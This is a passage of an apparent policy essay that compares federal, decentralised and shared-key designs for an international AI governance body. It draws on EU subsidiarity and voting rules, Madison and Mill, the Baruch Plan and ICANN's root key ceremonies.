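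If the host government is corrupt and the director is honest, the inspecting body looks less safe than it did with a corrupt director, because its main value to that government is the information it collects about everyone else. A treaty could also give all these powers to one body, whose director could then inspect her competitors, refuse them licences and decide how closely anyone inspects her own laboratory.

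## Federal designs: dividing powers between a common body and its members

Federal designs leave some powers with the members and protect them there, so that no one body holds every power. People have governed countries this way for more than two centuries, and the European Union applies much of the same method to states, so there is a long record of what happens when the centre or a strong member tries to get round this division of powers.

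### Federation, confederation and unitary state

In a unitary state, the central legislature can take back any authority it has given to local governments, as the British Parliament did when it abolished the Greater London Council in 1986. In a federation, the common government and the members each hold powers that the other cannot remove alone, so the US Congress cannot abolish Texas. A federation's common government also acts directly on people and firms. In a confederation, the common body acts only through the member states, which keep final authority.

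John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), thought a union had to act directly on citizens to be effective. The American states' first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, allowed Congress to ask the states for money and soldiers but not to tax anyone. Mill argued that when a union gives orders only to governments, no government will carry out an order its own majority dislikes. The union can then enforce the order only by war, and states that sympathise with the offender may withhold their troops or fight on its side. A federal government can instead take an individual to court.

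Mill underrated peaceful pressure between states. In 2003, for example, the threat of European tariffs helped end the American steel tariffs. But unlike a fine on the firm that broke the rule, retaliatory tariffs hurt industries that had nothing to do with the offence.

The European Union is hard to classify. It has only some of the six features that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003, revised 2022) lists as typical of a confederation.

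| Typical feature of a confederation | Does the EU have it? |
|---|---|
| Members may lawfully leave | Yes. Britain left in 2020 |
| The centre has only the powers that members delegate | Yes |
| Members can veto many decisions | Partly. They can on tax and most foreign policy, but not on most legislation |
| Decisions bind members but not citizens directly | No. Many EU laws bind people and firms directly |
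| The centre has no tax or electoral base of its own | Partly. Voters elect the European Parliament, but most of the money comes from member states |
| Members have not given up authority for good | Yes |

Andreas Føllesdal, who wrote the entry, calls the EU a hybrid but notes that many would count it as a confederation with several federal elements. Hybrid seems the better label because the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company without asking the company's home government, as a federal authority could, but the EU can gain new powers only through a treaty change that every member ratifies. Governments can therefore decide how far a common body reaches separately from who controls its powers. A federal plan for AI could give the body direct authority over companies while governments kept control of its mandate.

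### Madison's argument

James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, defended it in newspaper essays under the name Publius. *The Federalist 10*, from November 1787, defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. Madison saw no way to stop factions from forming, because a government would have to abolish liberty or give everyone the same opinions and interests. People differ in property, religion and loyalty, and they will fight over something trivial when they have no serious dispute. He therefore looked for ways to limit what a faction can do.

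Madison thought ordinary voting took care of a minority faction, since the majority could defeat it. He considered a majority faction the harder problem, and his remedy was a large republic. A large republic contains more interests, so any one is less likely to unite a majority. If most people did share a bad motive, they would find it hard to discover their own strength and act together, and people with dishonourable aims trust one another less as their number grows. He also expected a large republic to choose better representatives, because it has more good candidates for each seat and because a dishonest candidate has more voters to deceive.

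*The Federalist 51*, from February 1788, addresses the danger from rulers. It argues that each branch of government should have a will of its own and as little say as possible over who sits in the other branches or what they earn. Officials in each branch also need legal means of resisting the others and a personal motive for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. In a federation, the people divide power between two levels of government, and each level divides its share among separate branches. Madison called the result a "double security" because the two governments would control each other while each also controlled itself.

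#### When the members are unequal

Madison's argument is somewhat weaker for an international organisation. He was thinking of millions of citizens, whereas such an organisation has at most about 200 members, a few of them much stronger than the rest.

Adding members to an international body does not always add variety to the views on a given question. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, after a number of countries with no whaling industry had joined. The larger membership made a united majority easier to assemble, though the suspension may well have been right given the state of the whale stocks. Governments also coordinate more easily than scattered citizens, because they keep ambassadors in the same few cities, belong to standing blocs and can trade a vote on one subject for a vote on another.

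The larger gap concerns minority factions. Madison thought the majority could defeat them by voting, which works if the losers obey. He wrote that a defeated minority might clog the administration or convulse society, but could not carry out its designs under the forms of the constitution. A great power that loses a vote may not need those forms to go ahead.

Mill argued that a federation needs some mutual sympathy among its peoples, and that no member should be strong enough to do without the others' protection or to rival many of the rest combined. He thought a single state that powerful would insist on controlling the joint deliberations. If there were two, nobody could resist them when they agreed, and everything would become a struggle between them when they disagreed. His example was the German Confederation, where Austria and Prussia left the smaller princes little choice but to side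 with one or the other. Five years after he published this, Prussia and Austria went to war and the Confederation dissolved.

Unions that lasted longer began with less imbalance among their members. Virginia, the largest American state, had about a fifth of the population at the first census in 1790, and Germany has a little under a fifth of the EU's population today. Neither could outmatch the other members combined. An international body for AI, which two countries dominate, would look more like the German Confederation, however many members it had.

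Inequality among members weakens the case for dividing power less than it weakens the case for size, because a protected power can stop a majority however many interests there are. But Madison thought the means of defence must match the danger of attack, and a small state facing a superpower would need more than an equal vote. Protected powers can also shield abuses. The American states kept the power to allow slavery, and neither the size of the republic nor its double security protected enslaved people.

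### Listed powers, subsidiarity and proportionality

A federal constitution or treaty usually lists what the common body may do and leaves everything else to the members. The EU treaties sort its powers into three groups. The EU has exclusive power in some areas, such as setting customs duties. It shares power with its members in others, such as environmental law. In a third group, which includes education, it may only support what members do.

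Such lists of powers can be interpreted broadly. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court held that this covered wheat that an Ohio farmer grew largely for his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. In Europe, disputes are often about which treaty article the Commission chooses as the basis for a measure. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) objects that the Commission based an €800 billion defence plan on an article that is meant for crises and excludes Parliament from the decision. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026) replies that recent crises had needed exceptional responses and that the article let the EU act quickly.

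Two further principles govern the EU's use of its powers. According to Kodirov (2018), in *Reinterpretation of the Scope of the Early Warning System by National Parliaments*, subsidiarity determines "if" the EU should act and proportionality determines "how". Under subsidiarity, which does not cover exclusive powers, the EU may act only if the members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU, because of the scale or effects of the action, can achieve it better. Proportionality then limits the content and form of the action to what the aim requires.

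A proposal on river traffic shows how much judgement the subsidiarity test takes. The Commission wanted common rules for the information services that guide boats on inland waterways. It argued that separate national systems would fragment the market, since more than 75 per cent of inland shipping in the EU crosses a border, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). Sweden's parliament applied the same sentence of the treaty and objected that the proposal breached subsidiarity. The test requires predicting how well national governments would manage alone, and people who want the EU to act will tend to predict that they would manage badly.

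So it matters a great deal who applies the test. Mill wanted an umpire independent of both levels of government, with power to decide any dispute about the limits of their authority. The EU's umpire is its own Court of Justice, whose judges the member governments appoint together.

### Votes and vetoes

Once members agree on what the common body may decide, they must agree on its voting rules. Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, which Madison and his co-author Alexander Hamilton blamed for "tedious delays; continual negotiation and intrigue" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Majority rule with one vote per state could let small countries outvote most of the world's people, while weighting votes by population or money could let a few large countries outvote everyone else.

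A double majority is a majority by two separate counts. Mill admired this feature of the US Congress. States have seats in proportion to their population in the House of Representatives and an equal number each in the Senate, so a law needs the support of a majority of citizens and a majority of states, insofar as their representatives speak for them. Several international bodies also require double majorities.

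| Decision | First count | Second count | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Council, most laws | 55% of member states | States with 65% of the population | No |
| Global Environment Facility, when its council cannot reach consensus | 60% of participating countries | Countries that gave 60% of the contributions | No |
| Montreal Protocol, changes to agreed cuts when consensus fails | Two-thirds of the parties voting | A majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others | No |
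| International Monetary Fund (IMF), amendments to its founding articles | Three-fifths of members | Members with 85% of the votes | Yes, the United States |

The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects, mainly in poorer countries, and its voting rule prevents either donors or recipients from running it alone. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, pools more authority. Once the parties adopt a faster timetable for cutting a chemical the treaty already covers, it binds all of them, including any that voted no. States could probably accept this because neither rich nor poor countries can impose such a timetable on the other group. The parties have generally agreed on these changes by consensus, so if the voting rule has had any effect, it has been on the bargaining.

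At the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, votes depend largely on members' financial shares. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs 85 per cent. Under a simple majority rule, it would only be the largest of many voters. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double the members' financial shares and give emerging economies more votes. The US government had helped to negotiate the reform, and nearly every other member wanted it, but none of it could take effect until Congress approved it in December 2015.

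#### Blocking a law in the EU

The EU Council, where ministers from the member governments meet, passes about 80 per cent of EU legislation by double majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. A law needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of the 27, and those states must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any 13 states can therefore block a law, even the 13 smallest, which together have only about a tenth of the population. A smaller group of larger states can also block a law if it has at least four members and represents more than 35 per cent of the population. Abstentions count as votes against. A proposal that comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief needs the support of 72 per cent of the states, or 20 of the 27, which gives the Commission an advantage in setting the agenda.

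The four-state minimum is meant to keep a very small number of populous states from preventing a decision, as the Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains. EPLO's *Seven Steps for Comprehending the European Union* gives Germany 18.72 per cent of the EU's population and France 15.11 per cent, together 33.83 per cent, which is just short of the 35 per cent threshold. Adding Italy would take them well past it, to nearly half the EU's population, but the law would still pass if the other 24 states voted for it. To block it, the three would need a fourth country, however small.

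#### Votes and power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by counting the cases in which a voter's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's score is its share of all such cases. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51. Three coalitions can win:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it cannot win without |
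|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

The last column contains five entries. A appears three times, and B and C once each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because A can reach the threshold with either of them. A belongs to every winning coalition and so has a veto, though it cannot pass anything by itself. If the members raise the threshold from 51 to 52, A and C can no longer win together. A and B then have half the power each, and C has none.

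Luxembourg was once in C's position. Europe used weighted votes from 1957 until the double majority replaced them, according to Destatis' *New method of calculating a qualified majority*. Under the original weights, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. Because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes, their votes in favour could never add up to exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could not change the result on any such proposal until the membership grew in 1973.

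The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but in practice allies vote together, and ministers would often rather persuade a small state than outvote it. Luxembourg may therefore have had more influence than its score of zero suggests. Still, the calculation takes an afternoon, and a government that does it before signing a treaty will at least know whether its vote could ever change the outcome.

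### Holding the centre to its limits

Since 2009, national parliaments have been able to object formally to draft EU laws that they think breach subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two. A parliament or chamber has eight weeks after receiving a draft to send a reasoned opinion explaining its objection. A "yellow card" usually requires objections representing a third of the votes, but a quarter is enough for proposals on police and criminal justice (Fromage and Kreilinger, 2017, *National parliaments' third yellow card and the struggle over the revision*). The Commission must then review the draft and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. An "orange card" requires a majority of the votes and makes it easier for the Council or the European Parliament to reject the draft.

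Parliaments have shown three yellow cards and no orange ones:

- **The right to strike (2012).** The Commission proposed rules for cases where strikes conflict with firms' freedom to do business across borders. Twelve parliaments with 19 votes objected, Kreilinger (2016) reports. The Commission withdrew the proposal but rejected their argument about subsidiarity.
- **A European public prosecutor (2013).** The new office would prosecute crimes against the EU's budget. Fourteen parliaments with 18 votes objected, by Kreilinger's count, and the Commission kept the proposal. In 2017, 20 member states set up the office among themselves.
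- **Posted workers (2016).** The Commission wanted workers whose employers send them temporarily to another member state to earn what local workers earn. Objections came from parliaments in 11 countries, all but one of them in central and eastern Europe, where many firms competed on lower wages. The Commission kept the proposal, and it became law in 2018.

The withdrawn strike law is the only one of them in which the check may have worked, and even that is doubtful. The law needed every government's consent, and the Commission said it was unlikely to get enough political support, so it might have failed without the objections. Countries that did not want the prosecutor could stay out because the treaties let a smaller group go ahead without them, not because of the yellow card. The European Parliament says the objections to the posted workers law had no effect, and finds little evidence that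 reasoned opinions lead the Commission to change its proposals significantly.

Most parliaments hardly use the procedure. From 2010 to 2014, Sweden's parliament sent 50 reasoned opinions, while those of Estonia, Hungary and Slovenia sent one each, according to Kreilinger. In 2024 all the parliaments together sent 14, six of them from Sweden. The European Commission reports that no proposal attracted more than six votes; a yellow card normally takes 18 votes. One likely reason is that most governments control a majority in their own parliament and already vote in the Council, so their supporters have little to gain by objecting separately.

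The European Parliament wants to give national parliaments 12 weeks instead of eight to object to proposed EU laws, and a conference of their EU affairs committees has asked for the threshold for objections to be set at a quarter. The European Commission says formal changes to the procedure would require a new treaty. It has promised a joint reply whenever objections reach seven votes, but the reply itself does not change the proposal.

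#### Going to court

Member states have had more success before judges. In 2020 the EU adopted a rule requiring trucks that work across borders to return every eight weeks to a base in the country where their company is established. Lithuania and several other states challenged the package that contained it. In October 2024 the Court of Justice struck the rule down because the lawmakers had not shown that they had enough information to judge whether it was proportionate. The Court did not have to decide whether it was. In this case, judicial review worked as a check on the EU's legislature.

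A yellow card could not have done the same, because the negotiators added the obligation to return while they were settling the final text, after the national parliaments' time to object had passed. The European Commission notes that a lower EU court has also held that the parliaments' role covers subsidiarity but not proportionality. A parliament can ask the Court of Justice to annul a finished law for breaching subsidiarity, but none did until 2024, when the French National Assembly challenged a regulation on asylum and migration. The record on subsidiarity is weak. According to the European Parliament, the warning system had led to two court cases by late 2025, and the judges found no violation in either.

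#### The German ruling of 2020

A national court can also try to enforce the limits on a common body's powers, though it may not succeed. In 2015 the European Central Bank began buying government bonds on a huge scale to raise inflation towards its target. A group of Germans complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the bank had exceeded its mandate. The court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in 2018.

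On 5 May 2020 the German court rejected that answer by seven votes to one. It called the EU court's review of proportionality incomprehensible and said that the ruling therefore did not bind Germany. The German court thought the European Central Bank had not shown that it had weighed its monetary aim against the programme's effects on savers, house prices and government debt, among other things. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank supplied that reasoning within three months.

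The European Central Bank did not accept that a national court could give it orders. But it discussed proportionality at its next policy meeting and let the Bundesbank pass confidential papers to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases went on. The Commission began legal action against Germany in 2021 and dropped it that December, after the German government formally affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

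The ruling led to a fuller explanation but did not stop or reverse any purchases, so it falls short of an effective check. It also shows the risk of letting members make the final decision. If Germany's judges can decide which EU rulings bind Germany, judges in other countries can do the same. In October 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which critics considered to be under the governing party's influence, held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. An outside court may still be useful when an organisation's own review is poor or missing, as the EU's judges showed in the Kadi cases on UN sanctions, but the court's value depends on whether it is independent of its own government.

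### Do federations centralise over time?

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the US Constitution, predicted that the centre would gradually take over the states' powers, and much of American history supports their prediction. In 1913 state and local governments together spent roughly twice as much as the federal government, which now spends more than all of them combined. The wheat case was one of many in which judges read a listed power broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many scholars find that courts which settle disputes between the two levels tend to favour the centre, and cooperation on one subject often creates demand for cooperation on the next.

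The Federalists replied to fears about the centre by arguing that it should be well structured, not denied the powers it needed. One way to structure it well is to give member governments seats in the common body, and Mill praised the US Senate because state legislatures chose its members. But Americans amended their constitution in 1913 so that voters elect senators directly, and the state governments lost their representatives in Congress. The change was a gain for democracy, but it removed a federal safeguard, and a safeguard inside the centre lasts only as long as people want to keep it.

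Giving some power to the centre has also protected citizens from abuse by member states, so it is not always a loss of liberty. Southern US states used their protected powers to keep Black citizens from voting until federal law and federal courts stopped them. Føllesdal observes that federations tend to drift either towards a unitary state or towards the opposite danger, breaking up, as Czechoslovakia did at the end of 1992.

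Canada is the best evidence that federations do not inevitably centralise. Its founders, writing during and just after the American Civil War, wanted a strong centre, and the constitution of 1867 let the federal government strike down any provincial law. Ottawa used that power more than a hundred times, but has not used it since 1943. The provinces now run health care and own most of the natural resources, and together with local governments they spend more than Ottawa does. This is partly because of Quebec's determination to govern itself, and partly because the final court of appeal until 1949 was a committee of judges in London, appointed by neither Ottawa nor the provinces. The committee repeatedly ruled for the provinces.

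## Decentralised designs: several bodies, dispersed facilities and shared keys

A federation still has a centre that somebody could capture. A decentralised design is meant to leave less worth capturing in any one place, but people use the word "decentralised" for three different arrangements. Several independent institutions may deal with one subject, as they do with climate change. A single institution may spread its plants or computers over several countries. Or one act, such as unlocking a safe, may need the consent of several people. An AI authority could have any of these features without the others. For example, power would still be concentrated in an authority with data centres on five continents if one director could give orders to all of them.

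### Several independent institutions

Polycentric governance is rule by several formally independent centres of decision. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied it in American policing in the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small police forces into large metropolitan ones. She and her colleagues compared forces of different sizes in similar neighbourhoods. They found no sign that the large ones served residents better, although specialised work such as running a crime laboratory benefited from scale.

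Ostrom later applied the idea to climate change. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) summarises the argument that governments and others can start work at several scales, try different policies and learn from the results. But the small police forces she studied worked under the same state laws, and a court could settle disputes between them. International bodies mostly lack such common laws and courts.

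A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions for one subject, with no hierarchy among them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives climate change as an example. The UN climate convention, the scientific panel that assesses the evidence, the Green Climate Fund, the International Energy Agency and a network of large cities all work on it. Writers who call something polycentric usually approve of it, whereas "regime complex" mostly describes what states have ended up with. AI already has a small regime complex, made up of the UN's panel and dialogue, China's new organisation in Shanghai, the Paris Call and the talks between the United States and China.

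#### For and against a central AI body

Cihon and his co-authors treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised because most of its rules come under the WTO, while environmental rules are spread across hundreds of separate agreements.

Separate bodies can work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Nobody had authority over both the ozone treaty and the climate treaties, and nearly three decades passed before states agreed to phase down the replacements. A strong central body can also influence subjects outside its own. Cihon and colleagues point out that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Anyone who wanted those measures will see this as a drawback of the WTO's strength.

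Taking part in each additional forum also costs money for flights, reports and experts. A poor country with three diplomats in Geneva cannot follow a dozen forums, and campaign groups have the same problem.

One argument against central bodies is that they take a long time to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The later talks also covered services and patents and created the WTO, so the comparison is a little unfair, but a central AI body would probably have a similarly wide agenda.

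A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure would do more damage, whereas several bodies are unlikely to all fail at once. Cihon and colleagues admit, though, that a powerful government or company can send people to every forum while a small one cannot, so having many bodies does not reliably protect against capture.

A single institution also faces a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. This weakened the agreement for every country, and the United States later left anyway. If commitments are divided among several institutions, a reluctant power can accept one or two without accepting them all.

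Cihon and his co-authors favour neither side. They think a well-designed central body could be better than the present patchwork, but that a badly designed one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation" once states were stuck with it. Meanwhile, they would watch whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and move to fill gaps. Gaps remained at the end of 2026, when none of the bodies that governments had set up for AI could inspect a laboratory or stop a model.

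#### When duplication helps

The Carnegie Endowment expects several institutions to govern AI, whatever anyone would prefer, because the problems and the interested parties vary so much. It sees some advantages in this. Scientific assessment can include every country, while a security agreement can start with the few that have the relevant technology. Companies can join some bodies but not others, and states can begin with promises that are not legally binding. But Carnegie cites cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left the rules there badly fragmented.

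Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) are more enthusiastic. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, they call for a "network of networks", modelled on the internet, where traffic takes another route when one connection fails. They argue that overlapping bodies provide natural experiments, since some will work and others won't, and that no single failure stops the rest. They also accept that a broad agreement on military AI is impossible unless the United States and China agree first, which suggests that the network could not bypass either country on that issue.

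The value of duplication depends on the job. If five institutes test a model and one finds that it can help someone build a weapon, everybody can use the finding, so the other four may miss it without much harm. But if a developer needs a licence from only one of five regulators, it will go to the most lenient, and the other four will make no difference. If each regulator controls access to its own market, the careful ones can still keep the developer out of theirs. China and the European Union could ground the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did because each controlled its own airspace. So a proposal for several AI regulators should state whether a developer can go ahead with one approval or needs approval from every regulator.

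#### Does fragmentation favour strong states?

In *The Empire's New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue that much of this optimism is misplaced because powerful states keep international law fragmented to preserve their dominance. Weak states are numerous and want different things. In a legislature they could trade votes, with one backing another's farm bill in return for help on fisheries. In a treaty body that deals with only one subject, they have little to trade.

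According to Benvenisti and Downs, powerful states preserve this advantage in four ways. They prefer narrow agreements to broad ones. They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings, where coalitions have little time to form. They avoid creating independent officials and judges. And when weaker states gain influence in a forum, powerful states move to another one or threaten to. A small country can make the same threat, but few others will change their policy to stop it from leaving. The resulting muddle of agreements and forums also looks like an accident of history, so nobody has to take responsibility for it.

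The history of patents and copyright partly supports them. Developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property. Rich countries moved the subject to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests. Cihon and colleagues add that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

But the move ended at the WTO, which is highly centralised and covers many subjects, much like the venue that Benvenisti and Downs say weak states need. Developing countries did trade across issues there, but a common venue doesn't give weak states more to offer. They accepted strict patent rules partly in return for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods, and many later thought they had made a bad bargain.

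Weaker states have changed forums too. When UN talks that required consensus failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, Canada and other governments worked with campaigners to write one elsewhere, and most states joined the resulting 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China, the largest military powers, did not join, so the treaty does not bind them.

Some lawyers are less worried about fragmentation. Peters (2017) stresses the techniques that courts and other bodies have developed for fitting the pieces of international law together. Koskenniemi and Leino observe that new institutions have advanced interests that traditional law neglected. Both arguments address the fear that the law will become incoherent, but do little to answer the complaint about bargaining power.

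Benvenisti and Downs seem right about how fragmentation hurts weak states. In AI, the American preference for bilateral dialogue without a standing institution, rather than a common rule-maker, fits the pattern they describe. But a central body would not necessarily treat weak states better. Strong states can write their advantage into its rules, as the five permanent members of the Security Council did, or disable it from inside, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Poor countries would probably bargain best in the UN General Assembly, where they could offer support for safety rules in return for computing power. They would lose that chance if one group of states settled safety among themselves and another body handled access to chips.

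### Facilities in several countries

In January 1946 the UN created a commission on atomic energy, and the US State Department asked a board of consultants to help prepare a plan. David Lilienthal, who headed a government-owned power company, chaired the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, was a member. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that supervised the board.

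*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspectors could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons if countries kept running the dangerous plants themselves. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Governments and firms could still do research and operate safer reactors under licence.

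Ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If countries could not mine uranium even for peaceful purposes, any mine they ran would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to find out what it was for. Barnard and colleagues expected that nobody could hide a whole weapons programme, from mine to bomb, under such a rule.

The obvious danger was that a country would seize a plant on its territory. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its property against the host country, and considered a UN guard little more than a token. Instead, the Authority's charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones. The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, and Barnard and colleagues estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough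 weapons to affect a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep its stockpiles small and as hard as possible to turn into bombs.

Spreading plants across countries makes a seizure more likely but much less decisive, as long as the hosts don't act together. Suppose there are ten equal plants, and any country that hosts plants has a 5 per cent chance of seizing them over some period. If one country hosts all ten, the chance of a seizure is 5 per cent, and that country would get all the capacity. If ten countries host one each and act independently, the chance that at least one seizes its plant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, but a single seizure would yield only a tenth of the capacity and leave the rest with the other nine countries.

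#### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice for the task, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. He kept the idea of an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity. But he thought the consultants had designed only a warning system, and he wanted guaranteed punishment for violators. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a penalty.

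Wu reports in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, that the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions to their plan because they thought sanctions unworkable in the political circumstances. Lilienthal conceded that the plan would only give warning, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Under their plan, countries that saw a facility being seized would have time to respond, whereas Baruch wanted the response agreed beforehand.

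Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He wanted states to ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months, with a system of control to follow. He rejected any weakening of the veto. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because he expected the controlling body to interfere in countries' internal affairs.

The order of events was at least as hard to settle as the veto. At the start, every operating plant was in the United States, which intended to keep its bombs until safeguards were working. Barnard and colleagues had reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, their country would be in "a favorable position". The Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection while its rival still had both the plants and the weapons, before the balance that was supposed to protect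 everybody was in place.

On 31 December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The count helps explain why Gromyko would not give up the veto, since his government could expect to lose most votes on penalties. In 1947 the commission's majority added a useful safeguard by having states set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles in the treaty, so that the agency could not alter the balance alone. The Soviet Union voted against that report and in 1948 vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work. It tested its first bomb in 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

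A better offer might not have succeeded. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some attribute the plan's failure to the Cold War, secrecy and American domestic politics. One concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. Because the talks failed, nobody found out whether dispersed plants would have deterred a seizure.

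The idea would only partly carry over to AI. Advanced chips are somewhat like the plants of 1946, because a data centre full of them is hard to hide and a country that loses one cannot replace it quickly. Spreading chips among several hosts could therefore preserve a balance. But a trained model is a file, and a host that copied it could run it as soon as it had enough chips, possibly without anybody noticing. The other countries might then get neither the alarm nor the year to prepare. Putting a complete copy in each of ten countries would also give thieves ten places to steal it from.

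### Acts that need several consents

When a body holds something it cannot safely disperse, it can require several people to agree before anyone uses it. The internet has used such an arrangement since 2010 to protect the master key for its root zone, the top-level directory that tells computers where to find the directories for endings such as .com and .fr. The digital signatures that let computers detect forged entries all depend on this key, so anyone who could misuse it could make forgeries look genuine.

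ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Each site has seven officers, volunteers from the internet community who do not work for ICANN. Each officer has the key to a deposit box containing a smart card, and staff need the cards of at least three officers to switch on a device. About four times a year they hold a "key ceremony", at which the device signs the working keys for the next three months while witnesses follow a script and cameras broadcast the proceedings.

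The officers can only help to authenticate the directory and have no say in what it contains. Their consent protects against some threats better than others. Both sites are in the United States, so the facilities are badly placed by the standard of 1946, however widely the officers are scattered.

A body can also split the key itself, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is the number at which a sloping straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can redraw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require five holders instead of two, the body can use a curve that takes five points to determine. Whoever runs the computer that combines the points can copy the key, so that computer needs protection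 too.

#### How much protection shared keys give

Suppose nine people have keys to a powerful AI model and any five of them can start it. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Abuse requires at least five corrupt holders. There are 126 ways to pick five people out of nine, and the chance that only those five are corrupt is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 0.083 per cent. Adding the much smaller chances of six, seven, eight or nine corrupt holders brings the total to 0.089 per cent, or about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 10 for a single keyholder.

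Now suppose that five of the nine owe their careers to the same patron and do what the patron asks. If the patron has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance of abuse is at least 10 per cent, more than a hundred times the earlier figure. The other four holders give no protection, because the patron doesn't need them.

International bodies are likely to fall somewhere between these cases. If the nine holders came from three blocs of three, and each bloc acted as one and had an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised, an abuser would need two blocs. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. It is therefore hard to judge how safe a treaty with nine keyholders is without knowing who appoints them, who pays them and which governments could threaten their families.

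Requiring more keys makes abuse harder, but it also makes ordinary absences more likely to stop the system from working. The table keeps the 10 per cent chance of corruption and adds a 20 per cent chance, again independent for each holder, of being ill, unreachable or unable to travel on the day.

| Keys needed, out of nine | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance that too few holders are available |
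|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.00005% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% |

Requiring seven keys instead of five removes a risk of abuse that was already below one in a thousand, but it makes the system fail on about one day in four. That would not be worthwhile if the holders really were independent. Requiring seven would make more sense if five of the holders had the same patron, who would then have to win over two other holders.

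Several keyholders can also be absent for the same reason. By April 2020 the pandemic had stopped the outside officers who held keys for ICANN from travelling to its ceremonies. Some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony without them and prepared nine months of signatures instead of three. The officers had consented and could watch by video. But ICANN had given them the keys so that its staff could not act alone, and it had to collect some of those keys to keep the system running.

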